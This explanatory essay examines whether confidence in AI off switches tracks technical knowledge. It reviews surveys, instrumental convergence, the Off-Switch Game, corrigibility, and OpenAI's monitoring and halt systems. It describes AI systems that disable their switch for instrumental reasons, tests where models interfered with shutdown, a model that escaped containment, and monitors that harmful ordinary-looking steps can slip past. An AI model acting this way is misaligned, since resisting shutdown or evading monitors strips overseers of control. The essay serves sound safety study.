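# How people's confidence about AI safety fixes relates to their technical knowledge

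## The question and its terms

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One of the oldest replies to warnings about such harm is "we can always just turn it off". An off switch, or kill switch, is any means of stopping an AI system, such as pulling a plug, shutting down servers or cancelling the system's access to other computers. Some people are sure that such a switch would deal with a dangerous system. Others doubt it, and each side tends to suspect that the other does not understand the technology.

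The claim has supporters of very different backgrounds. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that even a highly advanced system would run in a data centre "with an off switch", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He called the idea of such a system escaping control "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, contrasted this view with the fears of business leaders, who presumably know far less about the subject. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent critic of the claim, described it in 2019 as perhaps the most frequent response among AI researchers, in *Many Experts Say We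 Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

There are two opposite explanations for this confidence. One is that the speaker knows too little to see the difficulty. Russell argues that a machine far more capable than people, pursuing almost any objective, would foresee the switch and take steps against it. Someone who has never met that argument will naturally think the switch is enough. The other explanation is that the speaker knows enough to dismiss a fanciful fear, and that the people who worry are the ones who lack knowledge. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, on public alarm about new technology: "when we don't know, our fearful minds fill in the details."

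Russell answers that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, founders of computing and AI, all raised concerns and can hardly be called unqualified. That is fair, but LeCun is hardly unqualified either. Eminent people disagree, so individual examples will not settle the matter, and one has to look at how confidence relates to knowledge across many people. Whether an off switch would work is a separate question, since people can be right or wrong about it whatever their level of knowledge.

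### What counts as a simple fix

A simple fix is a measure that someone claims is enough by itself to keep an AI system safe. The off switch is the best-known example. Another is to run the system on computers with no network connection, so that it cannot reach anything outside the room. A third is to have a human approve each action before the system takes it. People also suggest writing a rule into the system, such as a ban on harming anyone or a command to obey every order to stop.

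The words "by itself" are essential to the definition. An engineer who installs an off switch as one safeguard among several is not relying on a simple fix. Scribner describes AI companies working this way, experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the system and cut off the resources it needs. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall interviewed in September 2026, calls a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions". A person with that view can fully support kill switches and still have little confidence in a kill switch as a simple fix.

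The answer also depends on which system the speaker has in mind. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", but that a global one is almost impossible. Someone who pictures one company's server room and someone who pictures a program with copies in many countries may give opposite answers to a survey question without disagreeing. The word "we" is ambiguous too. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something. So a person may doubt the fix for reasons that have little to do with computers, such as distrust of how companies would act if a shutdown cost them money.

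### Wanting a fix, believing in it, and worrying

A person's confidence in a fix is how likely they think it is to work. Surveys often fail to separate this from wanting the fix to exist and from general worry about AI.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions from a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, 86% of whom agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Voters who think such a switch is easy to build can agree with this, but so can voters who think that no company has a reliable switch and that the law should therefore require one. The word "guaranteed" may even attract people who doubt that a reliable switch exists. Another statement in the poll combined a belief, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems, with a demand, that Congress ensure somebody addresses it. Although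 84% agreed, the result doesn't show how many would have accepted the first half alone. The summary of the same poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also reports that 56% were more concerned about AI's risks and 18% more excited about its growth, which measures general worry.

Lawmakers can also want a safety measure without believing it will always work. Hall mentions a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. A legislator could vote for it while expecting a shutdown to fail in the worst case, much as people want seat belts even if they doubt one would save them in a head-on collision.

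People's level of concern about AI should not be used to infer how dangerous they think it is, or the reverse, because they can expect extinction and still rank the subject below most others. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Reassuring answers also need careful reading. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 79% of voters felt that they controlled technology and 20% that technology controlled them. The question was about technology at large, and the share was the same as nearly thirty years earlier, so it probably reflects people's dealings with their own devices rather than confidence in an off switch for AI.

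In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 people in the United States how far they agreed that humans "may no longer be able" to switch off AI systems that have advanced far enough. This question measures a belief about the off switch, and they kept it separate from a question on whether AI's effect on society is good or bad. But the answers would be hard to turn into a level of confidence, because a person who sees a 5% chance of failure could agree that humans "may" lose this ability as readily as one who sees a 95% chance. Hou and colleagues also averaged the item with two others to get a score for fear of losing control, which suited their purpose but doesn't show belief about the switch separately.

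### Kinds of knowledge

"Technical knowledge" covers both machine-learning skill and safety familiarity. Machine-learning skill is knowledge of how engineers build and train AI systems. Safety familiarity is some knowledge of the research on how such systems might escape human control, and a skilled engineer may lack it. For example, someone can spend a career on image recognition without encountering instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would share sub-goals such as staying switched on. That thesis bears directly on whether an off switch is enough to control an AI system. A policy analyst may know the thesis well but be unable to train a model.

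Self-rated knowledge is how much a person says he or she knows, about either subject. Tested knowledge is what the person gets right on a quiz or some other objective measure. Self-ratings are quick to collect, so researchers often make do with them. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) has a single question with an eleven-point scale, running from no knowledge of AI at all to "I'm an AI expert", and a box in which people briefly explain their rating. An "AI literacy" scale sounds more like an examination, but the one in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) consists of statements that people apply to themselves, such as "I can skilfully use AI applications or products". A person who is comfortable with chatbots can score well on it with no idea of how anyone builds one. Even Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk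 and P(doom)?*, who took the useful step of asking AI specialists about machine learning and safety research separately, had them rate their own familiarity with each. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.)

Self-reported experience can be a poor guide to training. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had a degree in computer science or a related field, or who had taken a course on AI, yet 34% of the remaining respondents reported some or extensive experience with machine-learning tools. A respondent may reasonably count a chatbot as such a tool, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the answer as a sign of machine-learning skill.

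### Overconfidence and calibration

A person is overconfident when their self-rated knowledge or stated certainty is higher than their performance justifies. Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many statements a 90% chance of being true, about nine in ten of them are true.

Overconfidence is the amount by which a person's certainty exceeds their accuracy. If Anna takes a quiz of ten true-or-false questions on how AI systems work, says she is 90% sure of each answer and gets six right, her overconfidence is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. If Ben also gets six right but says he is 60% sure each time, he is perfectly calibrated on this quiz, though he knows no more than Anna. A third person who said 90% and got nine right would be as confident as Anna without being overconfident. People outside research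 seem to distinguish confidence from overconfidence. Parker, Somerville and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and Behavioral Consequences of Confidence in Knowledge*, found that members of the public described high confidence favourably and overconfidence unfavourably, a contrast that specialists in judgement and decision-making drew less sharply.

Certainty about one's own opinion also differs from confidence in a fix. In the survey behind *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants first said whether developers should build a particular AI application and then how confident they were in that answer. Someone asked the same two questions about an off switch might be very certain of their opinion but have no confidence in the fix, because their opinion is that it would fail.

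None of this lets researchers score beliefs about the off switch itself, at least for the systems people argue about most. If someone puts the chance that a switch would stop a machine far more capable than any human at 95%, there is no series of past cases to check that figure against. Researchers can test people on questions with known answers and see whether those who are overconfident there also trust the switch more, but that evidence is indirect. High confidence in the switch is not overconfidence just because a critic thinks it is mistaken.

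### What the evidence could show

Suppose that researchers ask a large and varied group of people how likely it is that an off switch would be enough to stop a particular advanced system. They also give everyone a quiz on machine learning and another on safety research, and they record self-rated knowledge, occupation and political values. Several patterns could come out. (The percentages below are invented for illustration.)

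Confidence might fall steadily with knowledge, from an average of 80% among people in the bottom third of quiz scores to 60% in the middle third and 40% in the top third. One would expect this if people trust the switch because they are unaware of the difficulty. If they trust it because they understand the technology, confidence should rise with the scores. Both could happen in the same survey, with confidence falling as safety quiz scores rise and increasing with machine-learning quiz scores. A researcher who combined the two quizzes into one "AI knowledge" score might then find no trend and wrongly conclude that knowledge has no bearing on confidence.

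Confidence might also peak at middling knowledge. For example, it might be around 50% among beginners, 80% among people with some knowledge, and 50% again among experts. A straight line fitted through those figures is flat too, so a researcher can find the peak only by comparing at least three levels of knowledge. The sample also has to include both beginners and experts. Surveys of specialists include few beginners, and surveys of the public include few experts. Comparing the two kinds of survey works only if their questions match.

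Confidence may depend on how much people think they know rather than how much they actually know. If so, people with equal quiz scores would differ in confidence according to their self-ratings, and adding quiz scores to the self-ratings would not help researchers predict confidence. A gap between the two measures is fairly likely, because people who do badly on a test tend to overrate their performance (the Dunning-Kruger effect). Researchers who relied only on self-ratings would then report that "knowledge" raises confidence, even though quiz scores would not have supported that conclusion.

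Finally, confidence may depend mostly on values or occupation and hardly at all on knowledge. In that case, an engineer whose company sells AI and a campaigner who wants to restrict it would give different answers even with the same quiz score, and high and low scorers within each occupation would answer similarly. An overall link between knowledge and confidence could still appear because people in some occupations both know more and doubt more, so researchers have to compare people within the same group. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough" is the hypothesis that doubt about a technology is lowest among its committed users and managers and higher among both its makers and its opponents. It is a mixed case because it links a nonlinear pattern in confidence to people's positions and only loosely to what they know.

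### Why a correlation cannot show that learning changes belief

Suppose a survey finds that people who know the AI safety literature have the least confidence in an off switch. Reading the literature may have lowered their confidence, or their doubts may have come first, since people who are already uneasy about AI have more reason to read it than people who think an off switch is enough. Something else could have led to both the reading and the doubt, such as a friend in the field or a job where colleagues share the same articles and fears. The result could also depend on who replies to the survey. Field concedes that specialists already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer.

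Machine-learning skill raises the same difficulty in the opposite direction. People who expect AI to go well are presumably more likely to choose a career building it, and some who come to expect otherwise leave. Hall mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who resigned in September 2026, citing existential risk. A survey of the company's staff a month later would have missed Coxon, so their average confidence would have appeared slightly higher even if no one who remained had changed their mind.

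Researchers can find out more by questioning the same people before and after they learn something, which at least establishes what came first. Assigning reading at random is better still, because who learns what then does not depend on how worried people already were. But experiments can test only small amounts of learning. An experimenter can hand out a few pages and measure opinions an hour later, but cannot assign ten years of engineering to half of a sample.

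## What an off switch must do to be enough

To call someone's confidence in an off switch too high, one needs some idea of how much confidence the switch deserves. One way to judge that is to break the claim into parts and ask how likely each part is to hold. An off switch is enough by itself only if all of these premises are true:

1. Someone notices the danger in time.
2. Someone has the authority and the will to stop a system that other people depend on.
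3. The switch reaches every running copy of the system.
4. The system does nothing to prevent the switch from being used.

The chance that all four conditions hold is the product of their individual chances, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who is 90% sure of each condition should be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). To be 95% sure of all four, they would have to be nearly 99% sure of each. Someone who simply pictures a hand pulling a plug is assuming that all four conditions hold and hasn't estimated how likely each one is.

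This calculation can underestimate how useful the switch is, though. A late stop may still prevent most of the harm, and people who fail at the first attempt may get another.

### Noticing the danger in time

AI companies can watch their models very closely because everything a model produces passes through computers the company runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if both targets are met, an hour could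 pass between detection and the pause. That is fast enough to stop many kinds of harm, but someone can steal data or break into a computer in much less time.

An alert also has to lead to a stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a case from September in which a research model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model interfered with the shutdown, so the case is evidence of unreliable machinery and slow human response.

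The more serious objection is that some dangers may never set off an alert. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Even complete coverage would depend on the monitors recognizing harmful behavior. OpenAI considers a model that writes out its intention to cheat easier to monitor than one that doesn't, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The same article mentions that OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together on a mathematical problem. No person could read everything that so many agents do, so people would have to rely on automated monitors. A harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking steps might then give nobody a reason to use the switch.

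### Authority and will

A company can stop its own computers whenever it likes, and there is now some evidence that it will do so even when stopping is expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". After the September case, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Commercial pressure therefore does not always prevent a company from stopping.

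But these pauses mostly affected research, and few people outside the company would have noticed them. Stopping a system that schedules surgeries or processes payments would hurt people immediately, and the alarm that prompted it might turn out to be false. The longer such a system has worked well, the more people will depend on it and the harder it will be to justify turning it off on suspicion alone.

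One response is to give more people the power to stop a system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project to build AI with broad human-level abilities, recommends emergency pauses that either technical staff or leadership can start. This would help when engineers see a danger that their managers prefer to ignore, though it would presumably also cause more false alarms.

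Governments could also order shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Officials might therefore have to work out what the developer had intended while the system was still running. The bill would settle who has the authority to order a shutdown for companies within reach of US law. Most American voters say they want a guaranteed off switch, but it is much less clear whether an official would use the power against a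 popular service.

### Reaching every copy

This premise is most plausible for a model that one company keeps to itself. The company holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and runs them on expensive chips in data centres that it owns or rents. It should know where every copy is, and it can stop them at several layers.

The most precise off switch is in the software that runs the model, which can stop one task while thousands of others continue. This works only on computers that run that software, and only while the software is working correctly. Operators can also shut down the chips or servers, or disconnect them from the network. This doesn't depend on the model's software, but it interrupts everything else on the same machines, and the operators have to know which machines to stop.

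The crudest way to stop an AI system is to cut its power. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". No program can run without electricity, however clever it is. But data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the mains supply fails, so somebody has to shut those off as well. Cutting the power also does not erase the model's weights, so anyone with access to the storage can start the model again later.

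None of these layers helps with a copy on someone else's hardware. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and thieves might steal weights that a company keeps private. Michael Vermeer's doubts about a global cutoff stem from this problem. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. Software it wrote and installed elsewhere, for example, would keep running. So this premise is nearly certain if a model has never left one company's servers, but false once thousands of strangers have downloaded it.

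### Why a system might interfere with the switch

The best-known reason for doubting the last premise is instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument in a 2008 paper. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a talk on the same material, Omohundro (2009) claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on a particular architecture as it learned and improved itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a version of the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, staying switched on is one of the sub-goals such systems would share, because a sufficiently advanced system will probably be the best available means of achieving its own goals. Acquiring computing power and other resources is another.

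A system can have a reason to disable its off switch without fearing death. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose that a system's only goal is to finish a delivery schedule, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. It will certainly succeed if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 0.9, so disabling it is the better plan if the effort lowers the value of success by less than 0.1. The goal doesn't include survival or the switch, and the figures would be the same if the goal were to win at chess or cure a disease.

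A common objection is that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. The delivery example answers that objection, but only by assuming that the system rates everything by a single goal, knows about the switch, can disable it, and has no training that pushes the other way. These assumptions are open to question. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a hostile account from a research group in Utrecht, interprets Omohundro as claiming that existing kinds of AI systems are goal-seeking systems for which the goal always justifies the means. If that is his claim, ordinary chess programs are a good counterexample, because they can choose only chess moves, which don't include disabling a switch.

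The counterexample is less comforting for a system that can write programs and operate computers, since it may be able to interfere with the switch. How far such a system resembles Omohundro's single-minded agent is an open question. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describes the arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offers formal models to make them more precise. In some controlled tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though such tests cannot establish how often this would happen in ordinary use.

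### The Off-Switch Game

If a machine's incentives could lead it to disable its off switch, perhaps designers can give it an incentive to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) explores this with a simple model of one machine and one human. The machine aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can take a proposed action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

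Say that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The machine knows these odds but not which case it is in. The human does know. If the human never makes a mistake, the choices are worth:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is best because the human allows good actions and blocks bad ones. The machine has no reason to disable the switch, since a press means the action would have done harm.

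Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

If the human is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5, still much better than acting, which is worth 2. At 40% the two are worth the same, and above that the machine does better by not deferring. The threshold is 40% because the machine is wrong that often when it acts on its own, so it gains from the human's judgement only if the human is wrong less often.

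With equal stakes on both sides, the same rule holds for any machine that thinks its action is more likely good than bad. If it is 99% sure, it should defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10, while deferring to a human with error rate *e* is worth 10 − 10*e*. If it is certain that the action is worth −10, it can switch itself off and get 0, while deferring is worth −10*e*. Either way, it has nothing to learn from the human. It gains and loses nothing by deferring to a perfect human, and any chance of human error makes bypassing the human the better choice.

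That is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. (Their own model of human error is a little different from a fixed *e*, because their human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. In this example the stakes are 10 either way, so the error rate is the same for good and bad actions.)

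The game shows that, at least in principle, a designer can get a machine to leave its switch alone without giving it a special rule about switches. But the designer can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that pushing uncertainty beyond what the evidence warrants lowers the value the machine can produce, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

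The model also assumes that the machine is trying to do what is best for the human. Much of the worry about AI is doubt that anyone can ensure this. Another assumption, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states explicitly, is that the human knows the value of the action. A person asked to approve a plan they do not understand might do no better than a coin toss. In the example, deferring would then be worth 1, and the machine would do better to act. Finally, the model assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

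Corrigibility research studies machines that accept correction from people, including being switched off. In an early attempt in 2015, Nate Soares and others adjusted a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown, but at best the machine was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later reply to the Off-Switch Game, models a human who communicates preferences to a machine. The machine uses them to estimate what the human values, then decides whether to defer. The paper confirms that the machine will never disable its switch if the human is fully rational, but when the human's rationality is limited, it will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

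This supports the case for building uncertainty into AI systems, but uncertainty is only a necessary condition and doesn't guarantee that a machine will defer to a human. In the worked example, the machine is very uncertain, at 60 to 40, and still bypasses a human who errs 45% of the time. The paper also models only a single round, and suggests that a repeated game may better represent people and machines that interact many times.

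### OpenAI's halt system

The most detailed public example of a working off switch in late 2026 is Control Room, which OpenAI uses to stop models in its research computing. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system is connected to every research workload in which a model produces output, and that it halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a task that should stop. The next time the task asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the task still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because computers store recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

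Control Room largely meets the premise about copies, at least within OpenAI's research computing. It works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking a model offline in its public services. Neither system could stop stolen weights from running on someone else's computers.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the research tasks that use the most advanced models. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is extending this protection to its other research. A model that disabled the switch would therefore stop itself. This is better than a switch that does nothing when broken, but a model that had found a way to run outside the system would not need to attack the switch.

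Control Room does less to support the other two premises. The 35 seconds start only after the decision to intervene, whether that comes from a person or the monitoring system. If a danger goes unnoticed for a day, the total delay is a day and 35 seconds. Monitors can trigger a pause directly, which should reduce the risk of another two-and-a-half-hour wait like the one in September, but they still have to detect the danger. Software also can't make people willing to stop a system that earns money.

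OpenAI built Control Room, but evidently thinks it needs much more than an off switch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth", which means using several safeguards in case one fails. 日本時事新聞 lists these as training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring them so that people can step in. The company tests its barriers by having teams of its own strongest models try to break through them. It also says that training models to behave well is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself, and that an incident in July showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

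### What specialists agree on and dispute

Few people dispute that a way of stopping AI systems is useful, even among those who doubt that it is enough. Russell is one of the doubters, yet *The Off-Switch Game*, which he co-wrote, calls the ability to turn a system off one of the primary tools for reducing the risk from misbehaving AI. People disagree about whether an off switch is enough, and for which systems.

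Hardly anyone doubts that an off switch is enough for a program that runs on one computer and has no access to anything else. For the most advanced models inside a company's own data centres, the main uncertainties are whether people will notice a problem and act quickly, and the September case suggests that these are practical weaknesses that better engineering can reduce. People disagree most deeply about future systems that would understand the switch, be able to copy themselves and plan better than the people watching them. Whether a switch would be enough for those systems depends on whether they would have incentives like those Omohundro described and whether designers could remove those incentives, which no one has been able to test on such systems.

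When a survey asks specialists whether people could always turn an AI system off, those who have the same system in mind may still doubt different premises. For example, an engineer may be quite sure that a company can cut off its own servers but have no view on whether its directors would give the order.

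## Surveys of AI specialists

Researchers who survey AI specialists usually ask when AI will gain some ability or how likely a catastrophe is. They rarely ask whether a particular safeguard would work. The main exception is Field, who asked 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning how far they agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Thirty-five percent agreed.

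The 35% who agreed are a minority, although in 2019 Russell had called this perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. The statement was sweeping, which may have lowered the figure. Someone who expects a switch to work 95% of the time could reasonably object to "always" and "just". The specialists were widely divided. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their mean answer was 2.76 and the standard deviation was 1.32, close to the 1.41 that an even spread over the five answers would have produced.

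### Who answered, and what they said

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included around 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms in five steps, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four terms came from machine learning:

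- machine learning algorithms
- logistic regression, a simple method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes
- empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data
- Markov random fields, a way of modelling many variables that influence one another

The other four came from safety research:

- the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably
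- scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than the people in charge of them
- instrumental convergence
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

Nobody took a test, so these are self-ratings throughout.

The nine statements are based on interviews Vael Gates held with AI researchers in 2022. Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety concerns from 42 transcripts, and turned the most common ones into statements. The table shortens them and gives the share who agreed and the mean answer in each occupation.

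| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
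| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

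Academics and people in industry gave similar answers about the off switch. Chance would often produce a gap like the 0.22 points between them in groups this small, so it is not evidence that people in industry trust the switch more. Safety researchers differed from both groups, with a mean of 1.29.

There were very few safety researchers, though. Field doesn't give the number, but all nine of their means are multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests about seven. The published share of 9.3% would be ten people out of 111, but the shares for the four occupations exactly fit 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, so many respondents probably didn't state an occupation. If there were seven safety researchers, their answers on the off switch added up to 9, and the lowest possible total was 7, so either two of them chose 2 or one chose 3, and nobody agreed with the statement.

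The gap between safety researchers and academics is 1.64 points, roughly three times what chance typically produces in groups of these sizes, so it is hard to explain by luck even with only seven safety researchers. But seven people drawn mostly from one fellowship are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general think.

### Tool or agent

People who trusted the off switch were more likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that people overstate catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". In the opposite cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the off switch 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among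 those who thought nobody should ever build AGI.

Confidence that an AI system can be switched off seems to be part of a broader view of AI as a tool. Someone who holds this view would expect turning off an AI system to be no harder than turning off a drill, and wouldn't think to ask whether it might resist.

The clusters are loose, however. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents fit neither type. Since 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible.

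Some of the disagreement may reflect different assumptions about the AI systems in question rather than different views on off switches. The off-switch statement refers to "our AIs" without saying how capable they are or when they exist, whereas the statement about tools specifies future systems. Safety researchers were also much more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI, so they may have pictured more capable systems. One respondent wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models. A third gave "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly" as the top misconception about catastrophic risk.

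### The link with safety familiarity

Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. This is the most direct evidence from a specialist survey on whether confidence in an off switch falls as knowledge rises, so the number of respondents behind it matters.

Only 23% of respondents, about 26 people, were that familiar with scalable oversight, and four of them (15%) agreed. Of the remaining 85 or so, about 35 agreed. If there were no link, a gap this large would appear in perhaps two or three of every hundred such surveys. This is decent evidence of a link, but the size of the link is very uncertain. With only 26 people in the familiar group, the true share who agree could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

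This result may also stand out because it was the most striking of many. Four safety terms and five key beliefs make twenty possible pairings, and on average one in twenty would pass the usual statistical test by chance. Field found significant correlations for some pairings but not all.

Much of the apparent effect of familiarity might come from a few safety researchers, who presumably know what scalable oversight is and almost all reject the off-switch claim. If all seven of them were among the 26, and none agreed, then four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. That is still lower than 41%, but in groups this small the difference could quite easily be chance. Testing whether occupation explains the effect would require comparing people within the same occupation, and the published results don't include that comparison.

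The figures for instrumental convergence are weaker. Familiarity with the term had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. That view also reflects general worry, not confidence in the switch. People familiar with the term were less likely to say that future AIs will be tools without goals (29% against 41%). This is more relevant to confidence in the switch, but the gap is again modest.

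Field's abstract mistakenly understates the share of specialists who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, giving it as 21%. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The remaining 16% knew a little about it, and some of the 63% had also heard of it.

Knowing a term is only a rough measure of knowing the idea. Empirical risk minimization is a basic principle of machine learning, yet 43% of these specialists had at most heard of it. Most of that 43% were surely using it, since training a model usually consists of reducing its errors on the training data. The same can happen with safety ideas. Since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AIs and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, at least 14% accepted something close to its conclusion without really knowing the term. They may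 have worked out the idea themselves or come across it in films.

### Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, explaining the research should make people somewhat less sceptical. The survey tested this with a small experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the statements again.

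One text was an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarizes fears about alignment. Another was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning mostly about other technologies. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, a *WIRED* news article about blocking malicious uses of AI, was the baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor human extinction.

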